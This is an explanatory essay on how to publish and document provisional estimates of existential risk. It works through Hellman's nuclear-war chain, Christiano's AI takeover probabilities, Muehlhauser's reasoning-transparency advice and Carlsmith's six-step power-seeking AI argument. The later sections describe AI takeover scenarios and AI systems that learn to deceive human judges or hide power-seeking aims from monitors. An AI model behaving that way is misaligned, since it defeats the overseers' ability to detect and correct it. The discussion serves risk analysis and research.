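# Publishing a Provisional Estimate of Existential Risk and Inviting Others to Improve It

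## What is a provisional estimate of existential risk, and what is it for?

An existential risk is the chance of an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Researchers study asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI) as existential risks, and some of them estimate the probabilities. For instance, specialists who answered a 2008 survey gave human extinction a 19% chance before 2100. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) presents that figure alongside later ones and describes it as subjective. A provisional estimate is a probability that its author publishes while expecting to revise it. The better ones show enough of how the author reached the number for other people to help revise it.

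### Existential risk is wider than extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and reworded his definition about ten years later. The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes both versions. Both cover the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides the second outcome into a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a civilisation that survives intact but is locked into a terrible form, with little or no value. Because existential risk includes extinction, an author's estimate of it should never be lower than their estimate of extinction risk over the same period.

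Exactly what counts as an existential risk remains unsettled. Bostrom's later wording refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, and people differ over which futures are desirable. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define a catastrophe by how things turn out or by what one could expect at the time, and whether the loss that matters is of expected value or of potential.

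Such choices can change the estimate greatly. Seth Baum, a risk analyst, explains why in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020): every definition sets a minimum severity, and the probability of existential catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds it. Rowe and Beard's *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018) includes an example in its catalogue of published figures. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation in 2015, gave a 5% chance over a hundred years to a nuclear war severe enough to start a chain of events that could permanently end civilisation. They gave 0.005% to a nuclear war that actually had that result or killed everyone. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and a careless writer could report either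 as "the risk from nuclear war".

### Credence, frequency and conditional probability

Some probabilities are frequencies, which come from counting past events. About ten influenza pandemics have struck in the past 250 years, so the annual chance of one is roughly 10 divided by 250, or 4%. A frequency is a guide to the future only while the conditions behind those past events last.

There are no past human extinctions to count, so an author can only offer a credence, which is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in a claim thinks it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. On the Bayesian account of probability, a person starts with a prior belief and adjusts it by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as evidence comes in. In most sciences the evidence soon outweighs the prior. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation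 of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that evidence on existential risk is sparse, so the prior has an unusually large influence on the answer. Of the 66 sources they reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. People disagree about whether such opinions should be published as numbers at all.

Many estimates mix the two kinds of probability. Astronomers have plotted the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the chance that one of that size hits the Earth in the coming century comes out at about 1 in 120,000. But scholars have to use judgement to estimate how likely humanity would be to survive the impact.

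Joining the two takes a conditional probability: the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 20% chance that tomorrow's train will run late, and a 50% chance of missing the connecting bus if it does. The 50% applies only to days when the train is late. The chance of a late train and a missed bus together is 20% × 50%, or 10%. In general, for any two events A and B:

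P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The traveller might also miss the bus even if the train is on time, for example by misreading the timetable. If the chance of that is 5% when the train is on time, it adds 80% × 5%, or 4%, bringing the total chance of missing the bus to 14%.

In 2008, the cryptographer Martin Hellman estimated the annual risk of nuclear war with a longer chain of the same kind, which Rowe and Beard set out step by step. He counted three events in fifty years that could have begun a major crisis, a rate of 6% a year. One of the three became the Cuban missile crisis, so he gave a one-in-three chance that such an event grows that serious. He then drew on the opinions of people who had lived through 1962 to estimate the chance that a crisis of that kind leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that one use leads to full-scale war. He gave each a range of 10% to 50%.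 Multiplying the four inputs gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Although the arithmetic looks exact, the result is a credence, because two of the inputs are frequencies but the other two are credences.

### A number, its reasons, or a model that readers can change

An author can simply publish their credence. The astronomer Martin Rees did so in 2003, when he wrote that the odds were no better than fifty-fifty that present civilisation would survive the century. Beard and colleagues class this with opinions given without clear reasoning. A reader who thinks fifty-fifty too gloomy can't tell from the figure alone which assumptions to dispute.

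Other authors, such as Clark Chapman on asteroids and John Halstead on climate change, present a good deal of evidence before giving an estimate. But Beard and colleagues think neither has a specific method for getting from the evidence to the estimate. Readers can dispute the evidence, but they cannot work out how much the estimate should change if they are right.

That requires a model, in which stated inputs combine by stated rules. Hellman's chain is a small one, and Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a well-known later example. More elaborate models include fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster through "and" and "or" gates to the failures that could produce it, and Bayesian networks, which can also represent how those failures depend on one another. Readers can replace an input in any of these models and recalculate. They can also change the structure by adding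 a route to disaster that the author overlooked or removing an unnecessary step.

Publishing the inputs to an estimate helps others find the source of a disagreement, as a dispute over laboratory safety shows. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that research on dangerous influenza strains would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads widely. Ron Fouchier did the same calculation with his own inputs, and the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Two answers that far apart are almost useless as evidence about the size of the risk, but the inputs, which Rowe and Beard list, show where the two sides disagree. Lipsitch and Inglesby used past accidents to put the chance of infection at 1% per full-time worker per year, while Fouchier put it below one in ten million. For the chance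 of wide spread after an infection, they used 5% to 60%, and he used at most 3 in 100,000. Fouchier argued that the past accidents happened without the precautions now in force, and at one point he assumed a tenfold gain in safety while granting that nobody knew its true size. A third party can investigate that assumption, which would not be possible if each side had published only its final figure.

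An estimate in any of these forms can be called "provisional", though the word means little when attached to a bare number. Calling an estimate provisional means that the author has given the best figure available now, expects to change it, and would like to hear what should change it. It does not imply that the figure will move in a particular direction, because an author who already expects it to end up higher has a reason to raise it today. It also does not excuse a careless first attempt, since other people may start using the number as soon as it is public.

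### Three uses, and how accurate each must be

Rowe and Beard distinguish three purposes for such a probability: predicting an event accurately enough to weigh the costs and benefits of preventing it, ranking risks against one another, and coordinating groups of people around a figure they can all accept for now.

Weighing costs against benefits is the most demanding use of an estimate, because any error in the probability produces a proportional error in the expected benefit. Suppose a programme costs $100 billion and would reduce some extinction risk by a tenth. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, if the risk is 1%, the programme prevents eight million deaths on average, at $12,500 each. If the risk is 0.001%, it prevents 8,000, at $12.5 million each. A government might readily fund the programme in the first case and refuse in the second, and thousandfold disagreements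 about risk are not unusual in this field.

A ranking of risks can be correct even if every estimate is ten times too high. Ord's figures for the coming century, which ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews, include one in ten for AI that does not share human aims and one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Both could be far too high and still be in the right order. But the order becomes less reliable if the errors differ from one risk to the next, as they well might, since the evidence about AI has little in common with the evidence about pathogens. The AI figure is only three times the pandemic figure, so a modest error in either is enough to reverse the order.

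An estimate used for coordination can be even rougher. In making a case for spending on biosecurity, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed, as a conservative guess, that any global pandemic arising from research on dangerous pathogens had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. People who accept that the true chance is at least that high, and that the spending is worthwhile even at that level, can agree on the spending without settling the real figure. Hellman went further and deliberately understated the chance of nuclear war, because he thought more people would then take it seriously. That may be politically effective, but it also means, as Rowe and Beard warn, that nobody should read his figure as an attempt to estimate the true chance.

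A number that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for another. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern included a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction in his discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an economist marks down future welfare. That chance compounds to almost 10% over a century. It was a modelling assumption, and Rowe and Beard think he chose it partly so that his audience would not find the discount rate too low. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traces how the figure was later used. A 2016 report by the Global Priorities Project called it an estimate and concluded that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *The Atlantic* based an article on the comparison. In *Fortune*, Geier's *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to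 Die in an Extinction Event* (2016) presented it as the Stern Review's own view. After a critic traced the figure to its source, the Project published a correction and *The Atlantic* amended its text. Stern's assumption was adequate for his discount rate, which would stay near zero even if the true risk were half as large. The comparison required measured risks of both extinction and car crashes, but only the risk of car crashes had been measured.

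Rowe and Beard recommend that authors state the intended purpose of their estimates. Beard, Rowe and Fox again stressed that context matters in deciding which kinds of claim are appropriate in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), part of a later exchange with Baum. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Baum advises first asking whether anyone needs the number. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He adds that decision-makers are often less interested in the final figure than in the analysis behind it.

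### Why the checking has to fall on the reasoning

The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom Rowe and Beard quote, remarked in 1983 that nobody can test a theory of the world's end by experiment, "or at least, not more than once". Weather forecasters learn how accurate they are by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but after human extinction nobody would be left to make that comparison.

Survival is a weak test too. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe this century and another gives 10%. The first gives a 99% chance of a safe century and the second gives 90%, so a safe century would favor the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. The outcome would also come too late to guide decisions. And if governments had taken precautions because of the higher estimate, those precautions might be part of the reason the century was safe.

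The substitutes for a direct test all fall short. Researchers can score people on short-range questions and give more weight to those who do well. But Beard and colleagues report that even superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy, did markedly worse on questions more than twelve months ahead. Beard and colleagues also see no obvious way to tell how short-range skill relates to long-range skill. Prediction markets, where traders profit from being right, cannot pay out on extinction. A market could pay out on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit, but someone would then have to judge how a near miss relates to extinction.

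If an author has shown the reasoning behind an estimate, other people can already check whether the evidence supports each input, whether each conditional probability really assumes the steps before it, and whether a route to catastrophe is missing. Beard and colleagues found that authors in this field very often had not shown their reasoning, even where doing so would have taken little extra effort. They attribute this mainly to concern for reputation, since an author who admits uncertainty may look less credible, and one who sets out the reasoning clearly makes mistakes easier to find.

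## What must an author state alongside the number?

People often ask Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what their users intend, how likely a really bad outcome from AI is. In a short 2023 post, he replied that the question has many versions, with different answers. He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, by which he meant that the world ends up governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. Such a takeover need not kill anyone. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI, meaning AI that could make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years.

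The three answers are consistent, because they cover different but overlapping sets of events. Christiano listed the parts of each figure, which readers soon redrew as diagrams in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. The parts fit together like this:

| What happens | AI takeover | Most humans die within ten years | Future irreversibly messed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans soon die | 11% | 11% | 11% |
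| AI takes over but most humans do not soon die | 11% | – | 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover, for example in a war | – | 9% | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | – | – | 15% |
| **Total** | **22%** | **20%** | **46%** |

A newspaper could accurately print any of the three totals as Christiano's "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI. He told a reader that he had written the post largely because people had misinterpreted some figures he gave on a podcast. He didn't name the podcast, but *Bankless* is a likely candidate. Al-Sibai reports in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* that he spoke there of a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. The later list gives 22% to a takeover of any kind and 11% to one in which most humans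 soon die, so a listener could have taken the 10% to 20% range to mean either.

Christiano also explained how much weight the figures could bear. They were best guesses that conveyed what he believed, and no calibrated model had produced them. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". That is not a standard unit, but it clearly rules out drawing any conclusion from the gap between his 22% and his 20%. (How far new evidence would move him is a separate matter, called resilience.)

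He also acknowledged the limits of his expertise. The 22% for takeover combines a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over and a 7% chance that those systems behave but build smarter ones that don't. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that figure, still less to the others. This matters most for the 46%, the most alarming total, because 31 of its 46 points come from guesses outside his work.

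### Outcome, deadline, condition and prevention

Christiano wrote his post to remove ambiguity, but readers still asked whether "dying" meant everyone or most people. He answered that he meant more than half of humanity. Yet his list at one point describes the 9% for deaths without a takeover as an extinction probability. He conceded that he had been imprecise and had assumed that extinction and the death of most people were nearly equally likely. Anyone concerned with humanity's long-term potential needs the two kept separate, since a civilisation might recover from a war that killed five billion people.

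A one-sentence definition can keep readers from comparing estimates of different risks. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) defines "x-risk" at the start of his post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* as extinction caused by AI. Many writers use the same abbreviation for existential risk from any source, so without that definition a reader might compare his remarks with figures for a much wider set of events.

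An author should state the deadline with the same care. Christiano's 20% covers the ten years after powerful AI is built. Because that period has no fixed start, the figure does not translate directly into a chance of catastrophe by 2050. A reader also needs an estimate of when such AI will arrive. Suppose she gives it an even chance of arriving by 2040 and accepts the 20% whenever it arrives. She then gets a 10% chance of mass death by 2050 following AI built before 2040, plus some further probability for AI built in the 2040s. Christiano set no deadline for the takeover figure, but when a reader asked, he said that almost all of the probability fell within the same ten years.

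When estimates lack deadlines, readers can mistake growing worry for declining worry. In November 2026 Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Because this figure covers a single year, someone who remembered only the 22% from 2023 might wrongly conclude that he had become less worried. In lectures that month, Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, called a takeover within three years a high risk and said that much of the danger lay beyond the first year.

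An author also has to say what the estimate assumes. Ord puts the existential risk from AI in the coming century at one in ten, but at one in five if AI with human-like general abilities arrives within the century. Both figures can be right if such AI is about as likely as not to arrive. A critic who contrasts the one in five with someone else's unconditional one in ten therefore hasn't shown that the two estimates disagree.

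The hardest assumption to pin down is how much people will do to prevent the harm. Christiano's 2023 estimates took everything into account, including the efforts he expected. He put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, but thought it would be about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. If the neglect continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first, the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80% or 90%. But he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent possibility. A company that wants its product to work will make some effort to control it, and it is hard to separate ordinary engineering from prevention.

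In the comments below the post, one reader put the risk above 95% if efforts to govern AI were absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano took the gap between that figure and his 50% as a sign of real disagreement. The commenter then explained that the 95% assumed only that whatever people tried would be insufficient. If precautions are insufficient to prevent a catastrophe, a catastrophe is close to certain by definition. The two still disagreed about how hard the technical problem is, but the gap between 50% and 95% did not measure that disagreement.

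Christiano's lectures are better on this point because they describe two courses of action. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be about a coin flip. With realistic policy responses he hoped for a much lower figure, though he still considered the risk exceptionally high. The coin flip is close to his 50% from 2023, so his view of an unrestrained race may have changed little, and most of his new alarm may be about how soon it could end badly. The comparison is loose because the two estimates rest on somewhat different conditions and neither has an explicit deadline.

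When authors do state these things, readers can tell a real disagreement from a verbal one. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the advice of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting: tie a prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting doesn't help when the prediction is that everyone dies, but the measure and the deadline still help readers compare estimates, such as two in Harford's column. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. A group of AI forecasters, in a project that Tetlock is part of, put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. If everyone dies, at least a billion people die, and Hubinger's decade ends well before 2050, so his answer to the forecasters' question would also have to be above 10%. Differences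 in definition or deadline therefore can't explain the disagreement, although different assumptions about prevention might.

Hubinger's figure is also a lower bound, so the best guess behind it could be 11% or 60%. In the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the first version of Carlsmith's report, a commenter warned against giving readers only a lower bound. A low figure is easier to defend and may be enough to justify the action the author wants, but readers never learn the author's actual estimate and anchor on the lowest number in the range. The commenter's examples include a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, which put the risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from machine intelligence within a hundred years at 1% to 10%. That estimate gives both ends of a range and a time limit, but the outcome is less clear because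 many severe catastrophes would not be existential.

In his phrase about 10% and 1%, Christiano chooses between two orders of magnitude, which is neither a bound nor quite a best guess. On a ratio scale, both 4% and 15% would satisfy it. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes the claim more definite, though the article quotes his original words.

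A reduction in risk stated as a percentage can be ambiguous. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Eight million is a thousandth of the world's population, so he must mean 0.1 percentage points, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. A reader who took him to mean a thousandth of a 10% risk would calculate that about 800,000 lives would be saved. Authors can avoid this ambiguity by giving the probability before and after the reduction.

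### The grounds for the number

A well-defined question lets readers compare an estimate with others, but gives them no reason to believe it. Christiano's post contains almost no argument for its figures. He was trying to clarify what he believed, and a reader who starts at 5% learns little from the post about whether to change that estimate.

Luke Muehlhauser's (2017) guide for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, starts from a question that people bring to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer it, they need to know how the author did the research, including any shortcuts, how confident the author is in each claim and why, and what could change the author's mind. Muehlhauser calls writing that makes these things easy to find "reasoning transparency". Its aim is different from persuasion, and a transparent report may well leave readers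 less convinced if it lets them see that an important claim has very little support.

His first recommendation is to open with a summary that links each main point to the section that argues for it. In a report on existential risk, a reader who doubts only the third step can then go straight to the argument for it.

Next, the author should say which considerations matter most to the conclusion. Muehlhauser criticises his earlier report on whether carbohydrates cause obesity for not making clear that randomised trials had counted for more than any other evidence. His report on insomnia treatments did better, because it stated that its conclusions came almost entirely from such trials. Leaving this information out of a risk estimate wastes critics' effort. If an author lists nine reasons for concern but relies on two, a critic can spend a week refuting one of the other seven without changing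 the estimate.

The third recommendation is to state how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports the claim. Words such as "plausible" and "likely" are often enough, but readers interpret them differently, so a probability may be worth the extra effort where a claim is important. For example, the main text of the insomnia report described its list of about seventy research reviews as fairly complete. In a footnote, Muehlhauser wrote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five, and he specified what kind of review would count and by what date, so that a sceptic could check.

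A precise number can come from a statistical model or from intuition, and without an explanation the two look equally scientific. Muehlhauser quotes the economist David Roodman's estimate of the chance of a solar storm as large as the one of 1859. Using a statistical model, Roodman had raised his best estimate from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade, and the top of his 95% confidence interval from 4.0% to 11.6%. In a report on consciousness, Muehlhauser himself gave probabilities that chickens, cows and other animals have conscious experience. These came from intuition, and he warned that he had little reason to think his judgement on the subject was well calibrated.

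Muehlhauser spends much of the guide on the kinds of support a claim can have. An author may have examined a study carefully or only skimmed it, and may or may not be qualified to judge it. A non-specialist's careful reading and an expert's quick skim both deserve less weight than they appear to, but for different reasons. Other claims depend on facts that anyone can verify, on the opinion of experts whom the author may be unable to assess, or on a simple or complex argument that the author may find strong or questionable. A general intuition about how the world works and a vague impression left by reading and conversation are near the weak end of his list. He also allows for a source that the author has forgotten but remembers trusting.

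He asks authors to label weakly supported claims, not to leave them out. A label can be as short as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which is one of his own. For some estimates of research costs, he told readers that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. When the reasoning is too long to summarise, or other people shared it in confidence, he thinks the transparent course is to say so.

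An account of the research process can do the same for a whole conclusion. The report on consciousness included a table that scored animals on four factors. Muehlhauser explained that he had started with intuitive probabilities, reflected on what seemed to be influencing them, and then filled in the table. Without that explanation, a reader might have assumed that he had calculated the probabilities from the scores. Anyone who publishes a risk estimate should make the same disclosure where it applies. If someone begins with a feeling that the risk is about 5% and then chooses inputs that multiply to 5%, the inputs may help to explain the feeling, but they provide no independent evidence for it.

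Suppose that a report on biosecurity contains this sentence: "Experts warn that engineered pandemics pose a real risk of ending civilisation, at around 2% this century." Rewritten by Muehlhauser's rules, with invented details, it might read:

> My best guess is a 2% chance that, before 2100, a pandemic from an engineered pathogen kills everyone or causes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. I assume governments keep spending on prevention at about today's level. I reached 2% by multiplying a 20% chance that such a pandemic kills at least a tenth of humanity by a 10% chance that the damage is then permanent. The 20% rests on two reviews of laboratory accidents. I read both closely, but I am not a virologist and cannot judge their methods well. The 10% is an intuition. I spent an afternoon looking for studies of how societies recover from mass death, and found none that settled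 it. I would most like readers to challenge the 10%.

The new version no longer mentions experts, because the author had no particular experts in mind. If there had been a survey, the author would have named it and reported its questions. The figure is still 2%, but readers can now check or adjust it. A historian who has studied recovery from past disasters, and thinks the chance of permanent damage is nearer 1%, can work out that the total should be 0.2%. A virologist can look up the two reviews. Someone who expects governments to cut their spending can tell that the author's figure would be too low in that case.

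### The author's position

Muehlhauser's reader wants to know, among other things, the author's expertise, biases and conflicts of interest. An author who wants others to improve an estimate has another reason to disclose these, because they suggest where help is most needed.

Gowers's post of 16 October 2026 is a good example from a mathematician new to the subject. He explains how he came to write it. Jacob Tsimerman had just received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, when he announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then founded an institute for mathematicians who want to work on the problem and invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers was neither an expert nor as worried as Tsimerman, but he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and, with stakes so high, wanted as many people as possible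 to think seriously about the problem.

He is equally open about his reading. He had put off the subject for some time, partly because he feared it would force moral responsibilities on him. Then a mathematician who had also moved towards AI safety gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he finished it within 24 hours. He describes his post as largely a reaction to the book and says it will repeat many of the book's arguments. He also planned to discuss a paper by Andrew Critch and Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone.

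Both works take the danger seriously, and a co-author of one of them recruited Gowers to the panel. This does not make his conclusions wrong, but it suggests that a critic should start with the best sceptical writing Gowers may not have read. It also means that a reader already persuaded by Soares and Yudkowsky should not treat his post as an independent source for the arguments it shares with their book. He makes no claim to originality and suspects that even the thoughts he arrived at himself are standard.

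Gowers also specifies his audience. He says that anyone more expert than he is should look elsewhere. He is writing for people at the stage he had recently left, which he describes by sorting arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people when they first consider the subject, the next holds the usual replies, and each higher layer holds replies to the one below. He admits that until recently his own arguments against the risk came from the bottom layer. He used them in a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, which was never released, and he thinks they probably didn't interest Yudkowsky. He hopes that readers who dismiss the danger for such reasons will at least learn that answers exist and that they need to respond to them.

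Gowers says emphatically that he is far too uncertain to try to persuade anyone that a particular position is right. He does hope to nudge people towards taking the problem seriously, which a sceptic could fairly call mild persuasion, but he states this aim openly, so readers can allow for it. He also mentions a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years, in order to ask what he would owe his infant grandson if he came to believe it. Someone searching the post for his estimate could easily mistake this hypothetical figure for it.

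Experts also have positions to disclose. Constantin reports that Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, and that he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen. Patel introduces him as head of the Alignment Research Center, which works on controlling advanced AI. It is hard to say which way a reader should correct for these positions. A board member might hesitate to alarm the public about his company's products, while the head of a safety organisation has chosen work that matters more if the danger is great. He may also know things that outsiders don't. The disclosure gives readers reason to examine his arguments more closely, but they can't use it to calculate an adjustment to his estimate.

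Prior beliefs belong in the same paragraph as affiliations. Muehlhauser told readers of his consciousness report that he had held its four main assumptions before he began and had come away more convinced of them, perhaps because the arguments were good or because of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Without that note, readers might have thought the investigation had led him to the assumptions. Authors who worked on a risk for years before estimating it are in a similar position and can say so as briefly.

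### What it costs

The invented pandemic sentence grew to about seven times its original length. Expanding one claim this way takes little work, but doing it for every claim in a long report takes a lot. Muehlhauser's extreme example is the charity evaluator GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. The review has 125 endnotes, a source or stated basis for nearly every substantive claim, archived copies of most sources and a list of open questions. He thinks most analysts should not attempt this much, and says that Open Philanthropy did not attempt it.

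In *Challenges of Transparency*, a post for GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky (2014) describes what took time when GiveWell published its reasoning. Almost nobody checked every claim, but readers followed the links for a few that looked doubtful. Since any claim might be checked, all of them had to be well supported, and a colleague who had not written the page usually reviewed it before publication. GiveWell also had to publish information about the charities it assessed. Staff showed them drafts and sometimes negotiated over the wording for weeks or months, and charities could withdraw from the process or retract information that was not yet public. Because few funders worked this way, staff also had to explain to each charity what to expect.

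Two years later, in September 2016, Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, stopped publishing a detailed account of each grant by default, though it still wrote about some in detail. It had already made occasional exceptions, it said, because writing clearly took up scarce staff time and because some recipients were uncomfortable with what it wanted to say about them.

Only some of these burdens apply to an estimate of existential risk. Its author has no grant recipients to consult, so the longest delays should mostly disappear. They can return if the estimate depends on private conversations, since, as Muehlhauser notes, experts will sometimes speak frankly only if they aren't named. The author must still spend hours writing and checking, and still risks their reputation. Karnofsky recalls a funder who kept the reasoning behind grants private because it fell short of academic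 standards and would not look credible. Beard and colleagues suspect the same motive among authors who leave out the reasoning behind their risk estimates.

To protect its reputation, GiveWell marked its guesses as guesses. Phrases such as "we would guess that" appear throughout its pages, and Karnofsky thinks they allowed it to share weakly supported views without losing readers' trust. He also found that much of the time spent on publication improved the work, since charities corrected GiveWell on key points. He judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but accepted that other organisations might reasonably do less. These judgements come from people who had made transparency part of their identity, and neither GiveWell nor Open Philanthropy measured how much readers gained. Open Philanthropy's later retreat from publishing as much suggests that, for some grants, the gain was too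 small to justify the staff time.

These items take very different amounts of work, however. The outcome, the deadline, the assumptions about prevention and the author's background can be stated in a few sentences. Documenting the grounds takes most of the work, and an author with limited time can concentrate on the inputs that are both important and weakly supported. In the pandemic example, the two reviews of laboratory accidents need only a citation and a page number. The 10% chance of permanent damage has no evidence behind it, so an author with another afternoon would do better to work on that figure.

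## How can a risk be broken into steps that readers can check?

The invented pandemic estimate had two steps, and a reader could dispute either. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives an estimate with six. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who then worked at Open Philanthropy, and critics still organise their objections around his six premises. His numbers date from April 2021, and within about a year he had raised the total from about 5% to more than 10%. The original numbers are therefore useful as an example of how such an estimate works, not as a measure of the risk today.

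Carlsmith studied the danger that, by 2070, people build AI systems that seek power in unintended ways and humanity permanently loses control to them. He chose that date so that many readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He calls the systems APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see how power over people would affect those plans.

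In plain words, the argument runs as follows:

| By 2070 | Credence, if all earlier steps hold | Chance that every step so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
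| 4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the new credence. Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%.

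### Why each probability must assume the earlier steps

The rule for two events, which gave the traveller's chance of a late train and a missed bus, extends to a chain of any length. For three steps:

P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

The 40% for the fifth step is the chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070, given that APS systems exist, people have strong reasons to build them, safe ones are much harder to make, and dangerous ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. On Carlsmith's figures, the chance that all four conditions hold is 13.5%, so the overall chance of disempowerment by this route is 5.4%.

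Readers can easily confuse a step's probability given the earlier steps with its overall probability. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's first four credences, then at the fifth step estimates how likely AI is to disempower humanity by 2070. She answers 5.4%, as his figures imply, and enters it in place of his 40%. Although she agrees with him about everything, her total is 0.7%, about seven times lower than his, because she has counted her doubts about the first four steps twice.

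Even a reader who avoids that mistake has to imagine how the world would differ if the earlier steps had come true. At the fourth step, for example, Carlsmith assumes that incentives are strong and that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones. Given those assumptions, he thinks a high-impact failure is much more likely. Imagining such a world is hard, which is one reason critics suspect that arguments with many steps are biased.

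*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the same six premises without the conditions. The omission does no harm there, because Thorstad disputes the premises and doesn't multiply their probabilities. But anyone who assigns probabilities to the premises in that list would need to restore the conditions first.

### What Carlsmith gave as grounds

Carlsmith explains each credence briefly, and for most of them he also describes what would make the premise false.

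The 65% for the first premise has the least support in the report. It comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on investigations at Open Philanthropy and on expert and personal opinion, but he doesn't discuss that forecast in the report. He encourages readers with different forecasts to substitute their own numbers, or even to choose a different milestone. The invitation is sensible here, since he has given readers no argument to assess.

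He gives 80% to strong incentives mainly because he expects planning and strategic awareness to be very useful, if not essential, for many of the jobs people want AI to do. His examples in a 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, include running companies and helping to design policy. The other 20% covers the possibility that such jobs don't need a planner, perhaps because a collection of specialised systems can do them. He is wary of trusting his intuition about what a task requires.

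The third premise, which gets the longest explanation, is about AI systems that are competent but have the wrong aims. In the talk, Carlsmith compares such a system to an employee who cleverly steals the firm's money, as opposed to an incompetent one who gives a bad presentation. Developers using current methods select systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, but they don't directly control what objectives those systems acquire. A system trained to win high marks from human judges might learn to deceive them. For reasons like these, Carlsmith expects a fully safe APS system to be very hard to build.

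Yet Carlsmith gives the premise only 40%, because a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets to count as safe enough. Developers can also restrict its abilities and monitor it, and training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The premise also requires the dangerous alternative to look attractive enough to use. A system that hid its aims might meet that condition, but Carlsmith considers this a fairly specific behaviour that people will probably be looking for, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many other problems. But a very profitable system could tempt people who overestimate their control over it, or who fear that a competitor will use one first.

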